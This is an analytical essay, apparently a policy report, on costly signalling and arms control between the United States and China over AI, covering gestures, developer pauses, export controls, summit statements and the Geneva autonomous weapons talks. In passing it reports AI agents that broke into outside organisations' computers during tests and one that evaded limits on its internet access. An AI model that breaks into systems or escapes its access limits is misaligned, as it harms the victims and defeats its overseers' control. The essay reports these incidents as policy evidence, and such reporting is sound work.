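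If monitors would catch a cheat only a fifth of the time, the deposit would have to be 70. Somebody also has to hold the deposit, and China might not want to leave such a sum where Western governments could freeze it, as they did with about $300 billion of Russian reserves in 2022.

### How large should a gesture be?

A state can also reassure a rival by restraining itself first and waiting to see what the rival does. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) found that this can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

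A simple example shows why the size of the gesture matters. A state first disarms alone in a share *a* of the competition. If its rival believes the gesture, it restrains itself in the remaining share, 1 − *a*. The payoffs for the whole competition are as follows.

| Outcome for the state making the gesture | Honest state | Expansionist state |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 3 |
| It arms and the rival restrains | 3 | 5 |
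| Both arm | 2 | 4 |
| It restrains and the rival arms | 0 | 0 |

The honest state gives up 2*a* by disarming first, where *a* is the size of the gesture as a share of the total, and gains 2(1 − *a*) if the rival responds. It will therefore make any gesture up to a half. The expansionist state, which is content with an arms race, gives up 4*a* by making the same gesture and gains only 1 − *a* by arming against a rival that has relaxed, so it won't make a gesture larger than a fifth. Gestures between a fifth and a half therefore distinguish the honest state from the expansionist one. The expansionist state would also make smaller gestures, and larger ones are too dangerous for either state.

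The range disappears if deception becomes valuable enough. Suppose arming while the rival restrains is worth 10 to the expansionist state instead of 5. It would then imitate any gesture smaller than 60% of the total, but an honest state won't risk more than 50%. Governments that expect AI to bring a decisive lead are in roughly this position, so they have good reason to distrust even a generous gesture.

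Kydd applied his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, who had to persuade Western governments that Soviet aims had changed. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. American officials dismissed this as propaganda, arguing that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests, so a pause would do it little harm.

In December 1988 Gorbachev went much further, telling the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, about a tenth of the total, without asking for anything in return. It would disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and withdraw the river-crossing units that an invasion of Western Europe would need. The cuts were partly an index in Jervis's sense, because they made a surprise attack harder whatever he intended.

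Gorbachev's promised cuts didn't settle the matter. He said he would remove 10,000 tanks, but by NATO's count the Warsaw Pact had about 51,500 in Europe to NATO's 16,400, so the Pact would still have had two and a half times as many. Brent Scowcroft, the new American national security adviser, suggested in January 1989 that Gorbachev wanted to make trouble within the Western alliance. The Bush administration spent months reviewing its policy. Many of its doubts faded only after the Soviet Union let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall later that year, which an expansionist state would hardly have allowed.

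The sequence fits Kydd's theory, since gestures changed more minds when they involved greater sacrifice. But the Soviet economy was in trouble and a smaller army saved money, so an expansionist government might have made some of the same cuts. American officials had also been watching Gorbachev for years, so the effect of any one act is hard to separate from that of the accumulated evidence. Yoder and Haynes (2020) avoided this difficulty by testing Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and reported strong support for it, though their subjects had far less to lose than a government does.

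### Four kinds of cost in AI

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023) was an early full-length attempt to apply the idea of costly signals to AI. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) had used signalling theory a few months earlier, but focused more on AI developers than on rival states.

CSET took its four kinds of cost from the political scientist Kai Quek. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek explains that Fearon's two methods differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two distinctions gives four possibilities, two of which earlier theorists had overlooked.

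| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Building facilities for testing AI |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now, but good conduct recovers some of the cost | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

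In Quek's experiments on how people judge the four kinds, all four made a message more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs helped when it was low. That is mildly encouraging for deposits, although the experiments didn't test whether people were right to believe the signals.

For an AI agreement, a signal's category matters less than whether the signal would burden a cheat more than an honest state. A testing facility costs both the same. Chip accounting is riskier for a cheat because the accounts may expose it, but the chips' owner could stop cooperating later. Quek recognises this weakness in some installment costs and suggests that a sender may have to tie its hands to make future installments credible.

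Tying hands before a domestic audience depends on voters punishing a leader who breaks a promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained from the breach. Foreign governments could still punish it, unless AI had already given the United States a decisive lead.

CSET also warns that some signals are unintended, and *Decoding Intentions* became an example. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board. Axios (2023) noted reports that the paper was one source of tension between the board and chief executive Sam Altman shortly before the board briefly removed him.

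### Why restraint in software is hard to show

Gorbachev could withdraw tanks in view of Western satellites. A government that decides not to train a model has nothing comparable to display, because an idle data centre may be down for repairs, and the training may be going on elsewhere.

Showing what a model can do is no easier. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan knew that its army was much better than Russian leaders thought. Fearon explains that Japan could not have persuaded them by saying so, and that explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A government whose AI model can break into a rival's networks likewise can't easily prove how strong it is or how much strength it is choosing not to use.

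A developer also cannot prove much by displaying a model's safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2024 that anyone with a model's weights might be able to undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Patell and Guest consider adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that set out how American models should behave. A rival would have to confirm that the models followed those rules, that nobody had since altered the models, and that no secret model existed without the rules.

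Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, says in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that outsiders should be confident that a developer's statements about risks and uses are complete, that the developer isn't planning to harm anyone, and that outsiders would see signs of any change of plan early enough to act. He thinks this standard is hard to meet but not impossible, because chips can be tracked and people still make the important decisions.

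He recommends trials like the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. He would begin with commercial AI systems and leave military ones for later. In such a trial, a government could show that it will tolerate inspection, which is easier to observe than restraint.

Even a convincing signal goes out of date, because governments and their aims change. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that an honest government gives way to one that would cheat. Trust of 0.68 would then fall to 0.61 after a year, below the level the stag hunt required. A state would have to keep sending signals, or make changes that later governments could only reverse slowly.

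### How a rival could read recent acts

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work in 2026. In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that can carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In August OpenAI said it had stopped some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. It announced a wider pause in September, after an agent evaded limits on its internet access. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, after disclosing that its models had broken into outside organisations.

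These pauses were expensive for companies in a close commercial race. A sympathetic observer could conclude that American developers will stop when their systems become dangerous, as a partner in an agreement would hope. But a developer with no interest in restraint would also stop to repair a system that was attacking strangers, and could then resume racing with a better product. OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model within a week of lifting the August hold. Chinese officials could compare the pauses to the Soviet test moratorium of 1985, and they couldn't see from outside how many chips had gone idle. They might also pay less attention to the pauses than to the reason for them, which was that American AI agents could now break into well-defended companies.

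In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The old pledge was an attempt by Anthropic to tie its own hands. The company rewrote the pledge before it had to either keep or break it, which supports Reiter's view that leaders dislike being bound. A rival could reasonably discount the next voluntary pledge from any AI company.

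More charitably, Anthropic's new position could be an honest statement of the conditions under which it would stop. A promise to stop while everyone else continues was never very believable, and in a stag hunt a sensible player holds back only if others do. But to Beijing, a policy of pausing only with a significant lead could look like an offer to freeze the competition whenever the Americans are ahead.

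In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier". His proposals, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, included placing independent evaluators inside AI laboratories. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Admitting evaluators is potentially the most informative of the companies' acts, because a company with something to hide has more to fear from them.

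The evaluation scheme becomes a costly signal only once the evaluators are at work and free to report what they find. Evaluators chosen by American companies might reassure the American public, but Chinese officials would have little reason to trust them, and might even see the scheme as a way for American laboratories and their government to coordinate more closely. Evaluators approved by both governments would be more convincing to China, but much harder for the companies to accept.

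A government can also signal hostility, as American export controls may have done. According to comments by the commerce secretary reported by CSET (2023), the controls of October 2022 and the stricter version a year later aimed to cut off China's access to the chips it needed for advanced AI. The second version closed a gap that Nvidia had used to sell China chips just below the limit. Because the United States gave up valuable sales, the controls were costly evidence that it was serious. Americans could describe them as a precaution against Chinese military AI, but a Chinese official could just as easily see them as a plan to keep China permanently behind.

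Relaxing the controls did not clearly reverse that impression, because Beijing could see the move as goodwill, a way to raise money or an attempt to keep China dependent. In July 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip it had blocked in April. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. About two weeks later a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. In December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The repeated changes also gave Beijing reason to expect more.

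### Does a company speak for its state?

A company that stops its own training can't promise that its government won't pay someone else to continue. CSET warns that private firms may have interests that conflict with their home country's, and that they count costs differently from governments. For example, a company might pause to protect its reputation with customers, and a foreign government would learn little from that about the state's intentions.

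*Anthropic Has a Strong Legal Case Against Trump's DoD* (Drew, 2026) reported in March that the US Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut off commercial ties, and that the company planned to sue. Whatever restraint Anthropic practised, the department could turn to its competitors. Patell and Guest note that the department had already given contracts worth up to $200 million to Google, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Anthropic.

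Foreign observers may nevertheless treat a company's abilities as its government's. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts responded to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go. The analysts repeatedly linked the company's achievement to American state power. If this is typical, American companies can alarm China by announcing a breakthrough more easily than they can reassure it by announcing a pause, because a suspicious government will attribute the breakthrough to the United States and the pause to the company.

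Closer government control could make company behaviour more informative about a state's intentions. According to Leicht's *Locked Down*, Anthropic had to negotiate at length with the Trump administration and satisfy it about the safeguards on its Fable 5 model before releasing the model. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes a wider move towards central control of powerful models in the United States. If companies need official approval to release a model, a delay may reflect government policy, but it could equally mean that the government is keeping the model for itself.

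CSET suggests that companies and governments can send stronger signals together. If OpenAI paused a training run, the US government could forbid other American developers from starting a larger one, and could let Chinese inspectors check that OpenAI's chips were idle. This would set back a government planning to cheat far more than an honest one, unless the cheating government had another cluster that the inspectors didn't know about.

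## What have states agreed about AI so far, and does the theory explain it?

As far as the public record shows, no government has yet let a rival's inspectors check that its AI chips were idle. Governments have agreed mostly on statements of principle, along with one channel for warnings and several promises to keep talking. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since rivals that can't check each other should prefer promises that need no inspection and warnings that help both sides, and should avoid limits on what they can build. Other explanations predict much the same, so to tell them apart we need to look at what each arrangement obliges states to do, who could detect a breach, and what consequences a breach would have.

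### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is narrower than a ban on AI in nuclear command, because it doesn't cover the warning systems that inform the decision.

Neither side gave up anything it was known to want. The United States had already adopted a similar rule for itself in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and a leader has little to gain from software that could start a nuclear war without him. Outsiders can't check the promise, because launch procedures are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and they might discover a violation only after a launch. But the promise can survive unchecked if each leader has his own reasons to keep it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call it a shallow agreement. It may still be useful inside each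 government, where an official who wanted to automate a launch would have to justify going against the president's public promise.

### A dialogue and a warning channel

During Xi's visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their published accounts differ on the timing of the next exchange and the name of the technology. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) that the exchange would take place "in November 2026", while a White House fact sheet quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) promised it "by November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides had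 agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

The dialogue requires officials to meet and exchange views. They had already done so once, during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, outlined plans to discuss how to evaluate advanced models before release and how to preserve human control. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working.

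By late November neither government appeared to have announced that the dialogue had met again or that the channel was open. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and either government could count that as the promised exchange. A commitment this loose is hard to break, and a government that broke it would face little beyond some embarrassment.

The incident channel could be more useful, although the two governments have not said publicly which incidents it covers. Triolo told VOA that he expects one trigger to be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, gave VOA the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

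Such incidents have victims, so a government that keeps quiet about one is easier to catch than a government that hides a training run. If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese engineers might find traces of it and ask why nobody had warned them. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. An accident that stayed inside a laboratory would leave no traces abroad.

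A government also has a selfish reason to report an AI agent that has broken into foreign computers, because the other side might otherwise mistake the intrusion for an attack and retaliate. Nuclear hotlines exist for the same reason. The channel may therefore work without enforcement for incidents that the other side would notice anyway. Triolo thinks how long it lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. That could be difficult, because explaining how an agent broke into a network may also show how to do it again.

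### An understanding that nobody wrote down

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. The leaders could put a promise in writing when they wanted to. They met Vladimir Putin the same day, and the three issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). In the Chinese account of the remarks, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls more generally for AI to remain under human control.

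Even Bessent's own words leave the rule unclear. He gave three versions in one interview, all quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the first, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, AI must not be autonomous "for major military actions". In the third, nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The strictest version would probably prohibit a warship's automatic missile defence, while the loosest would let a commander order an attack and leave a thousand drones to pick their own targets.

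Neither government can inspect the other's weapons software to see which version of the understanding it follows. A government accused of a breach could cite the loosest wording, and China could say that it had never agreed to Bessent's account. The understanding doesn't seem to have changed anyone's plans. In September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, as Frudd (2026) noted in *Bessent*.

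### Declarations on military AI

Larger groups of states have also signed declarations on the military use of AI. The table compares the main ones.

| Declaration | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| American political declaration, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
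| Principles, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 present | No | No |

Broadly, the agreements ask armed forces to test AI systems, use them lawfully, and keep people responsible for what the systems do. No inspector checks whether states comply, and a state that doesn't comply risks only criticism. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared governments' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because each wants responsible limits but fears accepting tighter limits than its adversaries.

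Statements about civilian AI have had a similar history. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which warned of possible catastrophic harm from frontier AI. At the Paris summit in 2025, China signed the final statement and the United States did not. Unlike these statements, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is legally binding. But it excludes national defence and does not require governments to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

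### The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

The longest-running negotiations concern autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision.

Consensus is hard to reach even when almost every state agrees. If each of the 128 states had an independent 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only 28% of the time. At 98% each, that drops to 8%. Real objections aren't independent, since small states often give way under pressure and large ones don't, so the consensus rule mostly protects powerful states.

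At the parties' review conference in November 2026, around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to a Guardian article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

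*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafting closely. Løvold favours a treaty, but his account shows how a large majority of states lost the wording they wanted, one phrase at a time.

| When | Mandate under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
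| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, including "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions |

The United States and Russia have long argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. That law requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. The drafts reflect the same view, since a new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law. Supporters of a treaty reply that the person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know whom, when or where it will strike, which makes the old rules hard to apply. According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly also said that he had no instructions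 from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

China has said since 2018 that it favours banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them as weapons that nobody can stop after launch and that can teach themselves to exceed their instructions. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban using this definition would restrict very little.

The final mandate gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews. The mandate forbids no weapon, and a state can fulfil it by attending the meetings and still block the result, so there is nothing to verify or punish. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to binding rules was "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had voted at the United Nations a month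 earlier for negotiations on an instrument.

### Why are the agreements so weak?

Nearly every theory of arms control predicts weak agreements between rivals, so the weakness of the AI agreements so far is poor evidence for any particular theory. Cases where the theories predict different outcomes are more useful for choosing between them.

The superpowers argued about inspections when they negotiated limits on nuclear tests in 1963, but no similar argument about AI has become public. Neither the United States nor China is known to have offered a limit on training runs that the other rejected because it couldn't check compliance. The two governments haven't even announced an exchange of lists of their largest data centres, many of which are already visible in satellite images. This suggests that the inability to verify isn't the main obstacle, since governments would otherwise be proposing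 limits on AI and then arguing about inspections.

Verification also explains little of what happened in Geneva. The CCW's parties banned blinding lasers in 1995 without appointing any inspectors, and a binding rule on autonomous weapons is no harder to check than a non-binding one. Dodge and Hochberg complain that courts would bind only the American side, and one could reasonably reply on similar grounds that a country may reject binding rules because nobody can check whether its rivals obey them. But Russia, which objected most stubbornly, seems to have less reason than the United States to fear its own courts.

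The belief that one side can win fits relations between the United States and China better. On 20 November, Trump told reporters, "But whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd. Bessent said that the United States must stay ahead, and that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". On this view, governments will accept rules that don't affect the race and refuse those that would slow it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but the leaders still met.

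China could reason the same way without being ahead. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a panel that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, VOA reported. In the earlier model of a decisive lead, both governments would then have a high p, the chance that cheating wins the competition for good. Their public remarks are imperfect evidence of this, because a president who tells voters his country is winning may hold a more cautious view in private.

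Lamberth and Scharre's simpler rule, that states resist limits on weapons they find useful, explains the conduct of Russia and the other large arms producers in Geneva. Russia is fighting a war in which both sides use drones heavily. It is not among the leading developers of frontier AI, so the hope of winning a race to superintelligence can't explain its conduct.

Domestic politics is most useful for explaining changes over time. The declarations on military AI were as unverifiable in 2023 as in 2026, but the United States endorsed the early ones and declined to endorse the one at A Coruña. In between, a new president took office who rejects what he calls "globalist regulation". The refusal is also hard to reconcile with the theory of cheap talk. If signing had no downside, every government should sign, including those that plan to ignore the text. The refusal suggests that signing does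 have a downside, perhaps because voters or companies at home may object, or because a declaration can become the first draft of a treaty.

A change of president explains only part of this. The Biden administration also preferred non-binding rules on autonomous weapons, and China stopped endorsing the military declarations in 2024 without any change of leader. Trump doesn't reject all arms control. In September he called for arms control negotiations with Russia and China, according to the White House fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). He objected to AI rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", a cost that limits on nuclear warheads wouldn't impose.

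The remaining explanation is that governments disagree about the danger. It fits the nuclear statement well, since almost everyone can see what might go wrong if software could launch missiles. It also fits the incident channel, which the two governments agreed on a few weeks after reports that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Other risks are harder to picture. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research group, told VOA that experts still lacked concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". A government that holds this view has little reason to accept a limit, even if inspections would work well.

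Governments also gave up very little for the nuclear statement and the incident channel, so neither shows whether shared fear would persuade them to accept a real sacrifice. With so few agreements, any ranking of the explanations is tentative, but the hope of winning and the usefulness of the weapons seem to explain more of the record so far than verification does. Verification may prove just as hard an obstacle later, since no negotiation has got far enough to test it. An American or Chinese offer to cap training runs would be a clear test. If the other side accepted the cap but refused inspectors, Coe and Vaynman's theory would gain its first direct support from AI.

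### Do weak agreements lead to strong ones?

Supporters of modest agreements argue that they help governments prepare for stronger ones. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no limits on harmful chemicals, but it gave governments a place to negotiate limits, which they adopted two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement in the US–China dialogue could provide a foundation for cooperation.

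Critics fear that a weak agreement will use up the political pressure for a strong one. Their best example is the 1963 test ban, which ended most of the radioactive fallout that had frightened the public, but the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing it. Defenders can reply that a complete ban wasn't available once Khrushchev had ruled out inspections.

The disagreement depends on how much the weak agreement achieves and how far it reduces the chance of a strong one. Suppose a strong agreement would remove 80% of some danger, and has a 20% chance if governments hold out for it. Holding out then removes 16% of the danger on average. If a weak agreement removes 10% by itself, and the chance of replacing it later with the strong one is s, the average reduction is:

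0.8s + 0.1(1 − s)

This is at least 16% if s is about 9% or more, so the weak agreement is worth having unless it cuts the chance of a strong one by more than half. If the weak agreement removes only 1% of the danger, s has to stay above 19%, so even a slight drop in the chance of a strong agreement outweighs the benefit.

By this standard, the incident channel looks like a good first step. It would need technical staff and, according to Triolo, company reporting rules, and both would also be useful for a later agreement on training runs. The Shenzhen understanding creates no comparable rules or staff, and it lets both leaders claim to have dealt with military AI.

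The Geneva mandate could help or hinder a treaty. Julien Thöni, who chaired the conference, said the work would clarify which weapons states could prohibit and which they could regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Any treaty would need those definitions. But the mandate also gives opponents a reason to resist talks elsewhere until 2028, and a veto over the outcome.

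States that want binding rules sooner could negotiate outside the forum that requires consensus, as others did over cluster munitions. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and within a week the UN General Assembly adopted the text by 154 votes to 3. Russia never signed that treaty, and the United States signed but did not ratify it. A General Assembly vote could also produce a treaty on autonomous weapons, though probably without Russia or the United States as members.
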